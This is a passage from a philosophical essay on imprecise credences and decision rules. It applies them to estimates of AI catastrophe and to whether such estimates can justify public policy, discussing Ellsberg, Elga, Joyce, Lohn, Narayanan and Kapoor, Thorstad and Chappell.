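| 1 | $100 | nothing | nothing |
| 2 | nothing | $100 | nothing |
| 3 | $100 | nothing | $100 |
| 4 | nothing | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. Suppose a person with these preferences has a single credence in each colour and maximises expected utility. Since she prefers bet 1 to bet 2:

P(red) > P(black)

Since she prefers bet 4 to bet 3:

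P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides leaves P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first line. The contradiction holds however much she values money, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing. Like Allais's choices, hers violate the sure-thing principle, since the two bets in each pair pay the same on yellow.

Ellsberg thought people choose this way because they dislike ambiguity, meaning a lack of information about the probabilities. The person knows that red has a probability of one third, but for all she knows the probability of black could be anything from 0 to two thirds. We can represent her beliefs by a set of probability functions that all assign one third to red but different values to black. If she judges each bet by its lowest probability of winning, she prefers bet 1 to bet 2 (one third against 0) and bet 4 to bet 3 (two thirds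 against one third), as people usually do.

### Whether the urn needs a range

In *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* (2014), Richard Bradley explains the same choices without a range. He simplifies the urn so that the 60 other balls are either all black or all yellow. The chance of winning $100 is then:

| Bet | 60 black balls | 60 yellow balls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 |
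| 3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose a person has a credence of one half in each column. She values a guaranteed $100 at 100, a two-thirds chance of it at 80, a one-third chance at 50, and no chance at 0. Bet 1 is worth 50 to her, and bet 2 is worth 40, the average of 80 and 0. Bet 4 is worth 80, and bet 3 is worth 75, the average of 100 and 50. She therefore makes the usual choices while maximising expected utility with a single credence.

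The explanation works if each extra third of a chance is worth less to her than the one before:

U(1/3) − U(0) > U(2/3) − U(1/3) > U(1) − U(2/3)

Her preferences therefore violate chance neutrality and linearity, neither of which Stefánsson and Bradley accept as a requirement of rationality.

Bradley suggests testing the two explanations with losses. Suppose each bet now loses $100 where it would have paid $100. Someone who dislikes unknown chances should still prefer bet 1, where she knows her chance of losing. But someone who values a one-third chance of losing at −50 and a two-thirds chance at −80 should prefer bet 2, because it is worth −40 to her and bet 1 is worth −50. Bradley cites experiments in which people avoided unknown chances of winning money but sought out unknown chances of losing it. Other experiments found little of either tendency, so the evidence doesn't yet clearly favour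 either explanation.

Even if Bradley is right about the urn, people may not have single credences about everything. He accepts that in many situations we cannot assign probabilities to everything relevant, and denies only that Ellsberg's urn is one of them. His explanation also relies on people valuing objective chances, so it applies only where such chances exist. The urn's contents fix the chance of winning each bet, but there may be no objective chance of an AI catastrophe.

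### Evidence too thin for one number

The main argument for ranges is about evidence rather than choices. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, rejects the argument but gives an example that motivates it. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should an onlooker be that the next object will be toothpaste? She has no statistics on such bags and no symmetry to suggest 50%. Answers of 18%, 54% and 91% all seem unjustified.

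How clearly the evidence supports a particular credence matters, as well as how much evidence there is. A person has hardly any evidence about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, yet her credence should clearly be close to one half. With the bag, it is unclear what her evidence supports.

Isaac Levi, James Joyce and Peter Walley all hold that a person with such evidence should not have a precise credence. Levi thought that a precise number would be arbitrary. Joyce thinks the person's state of belief should be the set of all the probability functions that her evidence does not exclude. On both views, someone with the same evidence and unlimited computing power should be just as imprecise.

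Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, quotes Joyce's explanation that a person makes ordinary comparative judgments, such as that one event is more likely than another, and the set of functions is a formal way to represent them. She doesn't have to keep an infinite set of functions in her head. She thinks rain tomorrow is more probable than snow if every function in the set makes it more probable, and she has no settled view if only some do. The set can therefore describe someone who cannot say how the probability of life on Mars compares with that of rain tomorrow, which Neth's and Savage's theories cannot do.

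When she knows the chance of an event, the principal principle applies to every function in the set, so her credence that a fair coin will land heads is still one half. The set can also reflect that an event may have no chance. In the earlier example, a person's credence in AI catastrophe was 0.06 + 0.4q, where q was her credence in a catastrophe given that it had no chance. She could keep every value of q that her evidence doesn't rule out, instead of choosing one.

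She learns by updating each function separately, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*. Suppose her credence in H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, and she discovers something four times as probable if H is true as if H is false. Her new range is 0.31 to 0.94. After a second discovery of the same strength, it is 0.64 to 0.98.

But if her range starts out including every credence strictly between 0 and 1, it never narrows, because however strong her evidence for H, some functions started so low that they still give H a tiny probability. A defender of ranges therefore has to exclude some functions from the start, even when there is very little evidence. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What determines membership of the representor in the UEV model?*, contrasts two tests for which functions belong in the set. One admits every function the evidence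 does not rule out, which risks making learning impossible. The other admits only functions the person has some positive reason to take seriously. That avoids the problem, but she then has to judge which reasons are good enough, and it is hard to see why that judgment would be less arbitrary than choosing a number.

A defender of single numbers can also accept that thin evidence doesn't determine a single credence. Elga allows that several precise credences may be rational on the same evidence, so one onlooker might be 30% confident of toothpaste and another 60% without either making a mistake. *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (2022) credits Jennifer Carr with defending precise credences even when the evidence is imprecise. On this view, Levi is right that the choice of number is arbitrary, but this isn't a decisive objection, because people often have to choose arbitrarily between permissible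 options.

### Rules for choosing with a set

A person with a set of probability functions may get a different expected utility for the same act from each function. She needs a rule for choosing when they disagree about which act is best. Suppose the head of a racing team has to choose tyres before she knows whether it will rain, and her credence in rain ranges from 0.2 to 0.8:

| Tyres | Utility if wet | Utility if dry | Expected utility |
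|---|---|---|---|
| Wet-weather | 10 | 0 | 2 to 8 |
| Slick | 0 | 10 | 2 to 8 |
| Intermediate | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Worn intermediate | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an option only if at least one function in the set gives it the highest expected utility. Wet-weather tyres are best if the probability of rain is at least one half, and slicks are best if it is at most one half. Intermediates are never best, because one of the other two always has an expected utility of at least 5. She may therefore choose wet-weather tyres or slicks. (Levi added further conditions that depend on the person's values, which can narrow the choice.)

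Walley's maximality is more permissive. It rules out an option only if some other option has a higher expected utility on every function in the set. The worn tyres fail this test because new intermediates are always better. New intermediates pass because they are better than wet-weather tyres when the probability of rain is below 0.4, and better than slicks when it is above 0.6.

Other theorists, including Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, recommend the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. The lowest expected utility is 4 for new intermediates and 2 for both wet-weather tyres and slicks, so she must choose the intermediates, which E-admissibility forbids. Unlike the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, this rule takes account of her evidence. If a better forecast narrowed her range to between 0.45 and 0.55, the lowest expected utility of wet-weather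 tyres or slicks would rise to 4.5 and she should choose one of them. The worst-outcome rule would still recommend the intermediates.

None of the three rules permits intermediates if she counts tossing a fair coin between wet-weather tyres and slicks as an option. Her expected utility from the toss is 5 whatever the probability of rain.

Planners facing long-term decisions sometimes use another rule, robust satisficing, which recommends an option that does well enough across as wide a range of plausible assumptions as possible. *Tough enough?* (Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad, 2022) defends the rule, looking particularly at methods that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation. If the team needs an expected utility of at least 4, intermediates are good enough across the whole range, while wet-weather tyres are good enough only if the probability of rain is at least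 0.4. If the team needs at least 5, intermediates are never good enough, so the advice depends heavily on the threshold.

Mogensen and Thorstad considered two objections. One is that doing well under more assumptions seems good only if those assumptions are likely enough to matter, so the rule may depend on the probabilities it was supposed to replace. The other is that planners could maximise some measure that rewards robustness, instead of settling for good enough. Their defence draws partly on voting theory. We can treat each set of assumptions as a voter who approves every acceptable option, and choose the option with the most votes. This makes the rule easier to understand, but somebody still has to decide which sets of assumptions get a vote, and splitting one set into three similar ones gives it three votes.

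### White's coin

Roger White argued in 2010 that the principal principle creates a problem for imprecise credences. In his puzzle, Mark has no idea whether a proposition S is true, but Jack knows. Jack paints over both sides of a coin that Mark knows to be fair. He writes S on one side and not-S on the other, and tells Mark that he has put whichever is true on the heads side. Mark then watches the coin land with S facing up.

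Suppose Mark's credence in S ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 before the toss. By the principal principle, his credence in heads was exactly one half. When he sees S facing up, he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if S is true. His credence in heads must now equal his credence in S, so at least one of them has to change.

Mark's credence in heads is the one that changes. Each function in his set gives S some probability x. The coin lands with S facing up if S is true and the toss is heads, or if S is false and the toss is tails. The toss doesn't depend on S, so these cases have probabilities of 0.5x and 0.5(1 − x), which add up to 0.5. The probability of heads, given that S is facing up, is therefore 0.5x divided by 0.5, or x. Across the functions, x ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, so Mark's credence in heads spreads from 0.5 to that whole range, an effect philosophers call dilation.

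If not-S had landed face up, the probability of heads would have been 1 − x, which also ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. Mark can work out both cases before the toss. White appeals to Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which implies that if a person is sure what credence she will rationally have later, she should have it now. Mark should therefore have a range of 0.1 to 0.9 for heads before the toss, even though he knows the coin is fair. If he kept his credence in heads at one half and narrowed his credence in S instead, Reflection would require him to have a credence of one half in S from the start.

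Someone with a precise credence of 0.8 in S doesn't have this problem. Her credence in heads becomes 0.8 if S is facing up and 0.2 if not-S is. She thinks the two results are equally likely, and the average of 0.8 and 0.2 is her original credence of 0.5.

Joyce accepts that Mark's credence in heads should spread over a range, but denies that Mark will be in the same belief state however the coin lands. A function that gave S a probability of 0.8 gives heads 0.8 if S is facing up, but 0.2 if not-S is. The range is the same in both cases, but the functions that give heads a high probability in one case give it a low probability in the other. Joyce concludes that Mark cannot know in advance which belief state he will be in, so Reflection doesn't require him to adopt it now.

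Topey objects that differences like this don't usually stop Reflection from applying. In one of his examples, Mark cannot remember who came to his party. He knows that a friend will tell him something tomorrow that connects Amanda's presence with either Becky's or Carl's, and that either way his credence that Amanda was there will be 0.5. What he believes about Becky and Carl will depend on what he hears, but his credence about Amanda should already be 0.5.

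The comparison is weaker than it looks. With precise credences, Reflection holds in the party example because Mark's present credence should be the average of his possible later ones. Each function in his set also meets this condition when he watches the coin, since x and 1 − x average one half. Reflection fails only if we apply it to the range as a whole, and the range doesn't show how the values are connected.

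Topey also argues that Joyce must treat S and not-S differently from the start. After the toss, Mark's attitude to heads has to match his attitude to whichever of S and not-S lands facing up. Jack's toss gives him no evidence about S, so his attitudes to S and not-S should be the ones he began with. If his attitude to heads depends on which one lands facing up, he must have begun with different attitudes to S and not-S, although he had no evidence favouring either. Joyce could accept this, because a function that gives S a probability of 0.8 gives not-S 0.2. But it is then less clear what the functions represent in Mark's psychology, since he would have said that he had no idea whether S was true.

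### Elga's two bets

Elga's own argument concerns two bets on a proposition H. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false, while bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. A person who cares only about money is offered bet A and, immediately afterwards, bet B. She knows in advance that she will get both offers, and she learns nothing about H in between. If she takes both bets, she is certain to gain $5. Elga thinks that it can be rational for her to take one bet and refuse the other, but that it would be irrational to refuse both.

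If p is her probability for H, bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars and bet B is worth 25p − 10. With a single credence, she refuses A only if p is at least 0.6 and refuses B only if p is at most 0.4, so she never refuses both. But if her credence ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, bet A is worth between −$5 and $12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. If she applies E-admissibility or maximality to each offer separately, she is allowed to refuse A and then B.

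Elga considers several ways to prevent this. One is for her to use the midpoint of her range, 45%, as her probability for H. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to her, and it is hard to see how evidence too vague to support a precise credence could support such a precise price. Worse, the midpoint rule can guarantee a loss. Suppose she knows that exactly one of three horses will win a race, and her credence in each ranges from 0 to 1. Each midpoint is 50%, so she would pay 50 cents per horse for a ticket that pays $1 if that horse wins. She would spend $1.50 on the three tickets and get back $1.

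Another proposal is that refusing bet A narrows her credence in H to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that she then accepts B. Elga replies that people shouldn't change their opinions without new evidence. Putting on a rain poncho, for example, shouldn't make someone who is unsure about the weather more confident that it will rain.

A third proposal is that when she refuses bet A, she should plan to accept bet B and then do so. Elga compares her with someone who is offered only bet B. Both have the same evidence about H and would win or lose the same amounts on B. Elga argues that if they care only about money, it cannot be irrational for one of them to refuse B and rational for the other.

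Levi accepts that a person may refuse both bets, because nothing obliges her to use the same probability function in both decisions. She can add, correctly, that a certain gain is no longer available by the time she refuses B. But she could have secured that gain by taking bet A, and she knew this when she refused it.

Sahlin and Paul Weirich explained in 2012 why Elga's argument has an exception, and Teddy Seidenfeld had already raised closely related points with Elga. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes that a person who maximises her lowest expected utility and looks ahead will take both bets. If she takes A, she will also take B, because the two together guarantee $5, while A alone has a lowest expected value of −$5. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B, because its lowest expected value is −$7.50. At the first offer she is therefore choosing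 between a certain $5 and nothing, so she takes A.

But as Elga notes, this rule can require people to pay to avoid information. Suppose that after White's coin is tossed, Mark can pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. If he doesn't look at the coin, his credence in heads stays at one half, and he buys the ticket for an expected gain of 10 cents. If he looks, his credence spreads to between 0.1 and 0.9. His lowest expected result from buying is then a loss of 30 cents, so he won't buy. He can foresee this, so under this rule he should pay up to 10 cents not to look.

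Seamus Bradley and Steele argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that Elga's assumptions are too strong, and that someone with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also disputes the principle about sequences of choices that Elga relies on.

A bettor can avoid the loss by choosing a policy for both bets at the outset. Refusing both is worth $5 less than taking both on every function in the set, so E-admissibility and maximality both exclude it. Elga's comparison with someone who is offered only bet B then raises the question of whether the bettor has reason to stick to her policy. He thinks she has none if she cares only about money. This is a serious objection for a lone bettor, but a weaker one for an institution that can bind itself to a policy before the first choice.

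### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn (2026) recommends a related approach to estimates of AI catastrophe in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He argues that our uncertainty about such a catastrophe comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness, and that a single probability hides the difference.

Lohn's main example is a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Lohn uses two measures from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence. Belief in a star is the strength of the evidence for it, which is 1/6 because only one side is known to have a star. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against a star, which gives 4/6 because two sides are known to be blank. The gap between them, 3/6, represents ignorance about the unseen sides.

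Lohn says that a reasonable person might put the probability of a star at 1/3, since a third of the sides she has seen have one. The chance of a star is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6, depending on the unseen sides, and the principal principle requires her credence to be an average of these, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. That average is 1/3 if she gives each unseen side a one-third probability of having a star, but another person could give them different probabilities and reach a different answer without violating the principle.

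Belief in this technical sense differs from credence, because Belief in a proposition and Belief in its negation need not add up to 1. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder, the Belief that he is guilty is 0.8, but the Belief that he is innocent is 0, because an unreliable witness might still have accused the right man.

Lohn suggests recording an expert's view of AI catastrophe as three numbers that add up to 1, for certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). He converts these to a probability by dividing C by C + N. An expert with a p(doom) of 0.25 might have the numbers 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. The Plausibility of catastrophe, which is C + I, is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second, where there is very little evidence either way. Lohn thinks, reasonably, that a policymaker should want to know which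 case the expert means.

The conversion gives strange results when there is no evidence against catastrophe. If an expert has a certainty of 0.001 that catastrophe will happen, a certainty of 0 that it won't, and ignorance of 0.999, the conversion gives catastrophe a probability of 1. It would be better to ask her for a probability separately than to calculate it from these numbers.

Lohn also shows how to combine the estimates of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. The result depends on how we assign the remaining 85% and 80%, and on how we treat disagreement. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting part of their evidence and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

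| How to treat the experts' remaining confidence | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| All certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| All certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| As certainty, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| As certainty, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

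In the second row, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the other 0.29 is conflict. Dividing 0.03 by the total weight of agreement, 0.71, gives 0.042, which is lower than either expert's figure. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer if we start with even odds and treat each expert as a separate piece of evidence against catastrophe. That makes sense only if the experts know different things. For experts who have read the same papers, Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging. Applied to the experts who are 30% reliable, it gives a Belief of 0.052 instead of 0.078 or 0.076.

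Lohn admits that these tools have an important shortcoming, which is that there are many combination rules and they sometimes give odd results. He also accepts that experts' figures for Belief and Plausibility would still be attempts to quantify the unknowable, and might be less accurate than their probabilities because analysts have had more practice with probabilities. He recommends the new measures mainly because they describe risk more clearly, and grants that probability may turn out to be the best tool. He therefore wants policymakers to keep asking experts for probabilities, but also to ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. The answers would show how much of a p(doom) rests on evidence, though policymakers would still need a decision rule to act on them.

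## The case that ungrounded estimates should not steer public policy

A minister who asks experts how probable AI catastrophe is, and how strong their evidence is, must still decide whether she may use the answer to restrict other people. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that she may not. They call their objection to governments using these forecasts empirical, because better evidence could one day answer it. They do not object in principle to giving unique events probabilities, or to academics forecasting AI catastrophe and companies using the forecasts privately.

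We can set out their argument in six steps:

1. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: from records of similar events, from a theory of how the event would come about, or from her own judgement.
2. No records exist of events similar enough to AI catastrophe.
3. No theory of AI catastrophe is good enough to yield a probability.
4. Judgement without records or a theory is guesswork, and nobody can tell whose guesses to trust.
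5. A state that restricts people owes them a justification that they could not reasonably reject.
6. So a state should not restrict people on the strength of these estimates.

Steps 1 to 4 are about evidence, while step 5 is about political authority.

### Records, theories and guesses

An insurer sets a driver's premium from the accidents of similar drivers, her reference class. Deciding which drivers count as similar takes some judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that different choices might change the estimate by about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice matters more in geopolitics. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have compared its exit with failed negotiations, countries leaving international agreements, or forced currency conversions. For AI catastrophe, people have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial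 revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of records. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the probability of catching a thief at exactly two thirds, because he has worked out that the thief is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel and only the jewel's location is unknown. Narayanan and Kapoor think asteroid impact is the only existential risk whose probability can be estimated in a similar way. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Some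 AI forecasters assume that a general AI system would need about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less well supported, and it doesn't address whether people would lose control of the system.

The only remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not regard as a further source of evidence. In their view, she is either drawing on records and theories without saying so or making up a number. Nor do they think a good record on other questions is a reason to trust her. Nobody would believe a good election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, and they think skill at forecasting elections carries over no better to AI catastrophe than to alien landings.

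They add that nobody could tell from a track record whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

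These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred concerns a risk below 1%. A test of only rare events would be much quicker. Suppose a forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability was one in a million. Almost certainly none of them would happen, whereas if 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5%. So we can detect this kind of exaggeration if there are enough comparable rare events to ask about. AI catastrophe may have no comparable events, but that is the reference class problem again.

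Even an asteroid estimate involves some guesswork, because the model behind it might be wrong and, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, no model can give the probability of its own error. Their contrast between asteroids and AI is therefore a matter of degree, though the difference is very large.

### What a state owes the people it restricts

Governments often act on guesses, so showing that the estimates are guesses is not enough to show that a government must ignore them. That conclusion also needs the political premise that a state should not "limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Philosophers call this kind of requirement public justification. Narayanan and Kapoor apply it to restrictions on open AI models, which anyone may download and modify. Those restrictions would fall mainly on people who build things with open models, many of whom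 don't believe in the risk. If a minister justifies the restrictions by citing a 10% probability of catastrophe, she has to be able to explain to these people where the 10% came from, and only the forecaster can give her that explanation. Someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't owe anyone an explanation, because anyone may ignore the odds.

The political premise does not depend on the claims about evidence. A minister might have excellent evidence that she could not share, such as secret intelligence, and still owe people reasons they could assess. Someone who agrees with Savage about how a person should choose for herself can accept the premise too. Two citizens can rationally have credences of 0.02 and 0.2, so the minister would need a reason to impose either one on both.

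But reasonable people disagree about almost every regulation, and if one reasonable objector were enough to block a policy, a state could hardly govern. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to want a weaker standard. They leave policymakers to judge whether a forecaster's explanation is convincing enough, and they ask for less justification when the stakes are lower, as in preparing for economic disruption.

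The premise also protects people from restrictions but not from each other. A citizen who fears that an AI company may kill her could ask how the state justifies letting the company continue. If a minister answers that her fear is only a guess, she can reply that the company's confidence is a guess too. The state owes her a justification only if permitting a danger is enough like imposing it, and people who accept the premise can disagree about that.

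### Whether doubt favours inaction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that would be worthwhile across a range of risk estimates. They also say that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay reasonably asked how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate. They are comparing the probability of catastrophe with and without restrictions, and they have no reference class or tested theory for that comparison either. They promised to argue for the claim in a later essay, but by the standard they set in this essay, a government could not rely on it.

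They do have a reason to scrutinise high estimates more than low ones, because people use the high ones to argue for limiting others' freedom. They would want to scrutinise low estimates as well if anyone used them for that purpose. This reason supports leaving people free while the risk is unknown, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. A government that declines to restrict AI on this ground should admit that it does not know how dangerous AI is.

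A technical product manager at Metaculus, a forecasting platform, replied to the essay in a personal capacity, but the platform depends on people finding forecasts useful. The reply's main point is that people who avoid numbers end up making vague forecasts instead. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, write of policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible", a word readers may take to mean very different probabilities. They make the opposite complaint, that numbers cause confusion. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by describing her p(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic.

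The reply gives an example of how numbers can clarify a disagreement. One person puts the probability of AI catastrophe at one in a million, and another puts it at 10%. Both would raise their estimates if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic thinks such an attack has a 1% chance of happening, and would move to one in a thousand if it did. The other person thinks it has an 80% chance, and would move only to 10.2%.

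The sceptic's three numbers are inconsistent. If she gives a 1% probability to an attack that would raise her estimate to one in a thousand, her present estimate must be at least 1% of one in a thousand, which is one in 100,000. This supports the use of numbers, because nobody could have noticed the inconsistency if she had only said that a catastrophe was very unlikely and that an attack would worry her. But she cannot tell from it which of the three numbers to change, so it is not yet a reason to restrict anybody.

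The reply also cites Metaculus forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% by 11 February 2022, when some commentators were still ruling out an invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence that forecasts can inform a government, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works in geopolitics, where forecasters have a track record and often learn within months whether they were right.

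Another comment on the essay raises a problem that better forecasters would not solve. An estimate of asteroid risk usually assumes that nobody will try to deflect the asteroid, so it shows a government what would happen if it did nothing. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. A p(doom) therefore includes a guess about future precautions, and a minister usually can't tell what that guess is.

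### Guesses and measurements on one scale

Vaden Masrani's attack on credences includes a narrower complaint, that people compare guesses with measurements as though they were the same kind of number. His target is an example by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill about a donor with $10,000. If a malaria charity saves one life for every $3,500, her gift would save about three lives. Greaves and MacAskill then suppose that $1 billion spent on AI safety would lower the probability of existential catastrophe by 0.001%, and that a quadrillion people are yet to live. Her gift is one part in 100,000 of the billion, so the number of lives it would save in expectation is:

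10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × 10¹⁵ = 10⁵

On this calculation, AI safety work would save a hundred thousand lives and malaria work would save three. The malaria figure comes from careful measurement, but the 0.001% is an assumption. Masrani objects that anyone free to choose the assumptions could use the same method to take money from any charity, including one for AI safety, by imagining a larger danger.

In *Probabilities Without Measurements*, Masrani uses an argument of Karl Popper's to show that such assumptions can never be more than guesses. Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on discoveries that nobody can know in advance. Masrani extends this to probabilities, arguing that a forecaster who gives AI catastrophe a probability of 10% would have to spread her credence over possibilities she cannot yet describe. But she need not describe each one, since "catastrophe"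 and "no catastrophe" together cover every possible future. A doctor in 1900 who could not have described penicillin could still have had a sensible opinion on whether deaths from infection would halve by 1950.

Masrani's correspondent Mauricio replied that people have only their credences to act on, and that these are useful if they are correlated with objective probabilities. Masrani answered that there are no objective probabilities for the future of humanity. If he is right, the principal principle may seem to support treating the two charities differently. Under the principle, if the donor accepts the trials of bed nets, her credence that a net will save a child should match the chance they established, but she is free to choose almost any credence that her gift would prevent an AI catastrophe.

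That difference affects how she may arrive at her credences, but not how she may use them. If anything, the principle helps her compare the two charities, because it turns the malaria data into a credence, the same kind of quantity as the guess. Someone who wants to give the guess less weight needs another reason.

The donor's credence about bed nets is more resilient than her credence about AI. Further evidence will hardly change the first, but one good argument might cut the second a hundredfold, so it may be worth investigating AI risk before she gives. If her credences are imprecise, she could also have a narrow range for malaria and a very wide one for AI, and compare the two by the low end of each range. And people who pick the largest of many guesses are likely to pick an overestimate. These considerations could justify cutting the figure of a hundred thousand lives by several orders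 of magnitude, but they don't justify a rule that guesses count for nothing.

### A small probability of enormous stakes

The donor's figure of a hundred thousand lives depends as much on the quadrillion future people as on the guessed probability. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think extinction is likely cannot easily count on such a long future. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, and every century humanity survives has the same value. The expected value of the future is then 0.8/0.2, or four times the value of one century. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, adds only a tenth of a century's value, because the risk returns to 20% in the next century.

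The result is very different if the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low, which is known as the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk fell to 1 in 100,000 per century after this one, the same reduction would be worth 2,000 centuries. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is not well supported.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) that the stakes can be high even if the hypothesis is probably false. He argues that one credible model with extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, unless an opposite possibility cancels it out. If a person has 99% credence in a constant risk and 1% in the time of perils, for example, the reduction is worth 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 2,000, or about 20 centuries.

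Thorstad answered in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), where he calls this move the nontrivial probability gambit. Anyone can invent hypotheses with enormous stakes, such as one on which everyone in the future has to listen to endless Christmas carols. The probabilities of mutually exclusive hypotheses cannot add up to more than 1, so most of them must be very improbable. The versions of the time of perils hypothesis that make the future most valuable require the risk to be very high now, perhaps 10–20% a century, to fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and to stay low for a million years or more. Thorstad does not find it obvious that this combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻¹⁵. If its probability is one in a million, the reduction in the example is worth 0.102 centuries, hardly more than if the hypothesis were false.

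He also thinks defenders would weaken their case by repeating this move. If an argument relies on eight independent claims, each with a probability of 1%, the probability that all are true is 10⁻¹⁶. That is below 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, the threshold under which the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes ignoring a possibility altogether.

In comments on Thorstad's post, Chappell complained that Thorstad had misread him. He said that the 1% illustrated how expected value works and was not an estimate he expected sceptics to accept, and that he had already made an exception for possibilities that cancel out. Chappell accepts that people may give a claim a vanishingly low credence if they sincerely think it deserves one. He does this himself with Pascal's muggers, imaginary strangers who promise astronomical rewards for a small payment, but he finds the time of perils far more credible.

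A commenter on Chappell's post suggested that the risk need not fall so sharply. If it is one fifth this century, one sixth in the next, one seventh in the one after and so on, the expected length of the future is infinite. But the first million centuries contribute only about 49 centuries to that expected length, so a future long enough to dominate the calculation seems to need a steeper fall in risk, or centuries that become much more valuable over time.

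Chappell is right about the logic, since a claim that is "probably false" could have a probability of 1% or one in a million. But the result depends on which figure is closer to a reasonable estimate, and Thorstad is right that stating a number is not evidence for it.

A government can care about AI without settling this dispute. With about eight billion people alive now, a 1 in 1,000 probability that AI kills them all means eight million expected deaths, without counting future generations. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) asks whether philosophers who dismiss AI risk think that it is negligible, or that people should ignore it even though it isn't. He finds both views unreasonable. Someone who accepts the political premise can answer that the risk may not be negligible, but that nobody has yet given a reason for believing in it that would entitle a state to restrict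 people.

### Greater damage, lower bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Huw Price (2023), a philosopher who helped to run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, puts the burden of proof on those who want to set the risk aside. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Expected utility theory has the same implication, since the minister's threshold of 1 in 500 for requiring a safety test would fall if she thought a catastrophe would be even worse.

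Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at the supplier Thiokol had warned that seals in the booster rockets might fail in the cold. NASA officials were dismissive, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the figure at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Even that risk would mean 800 expected deaths.

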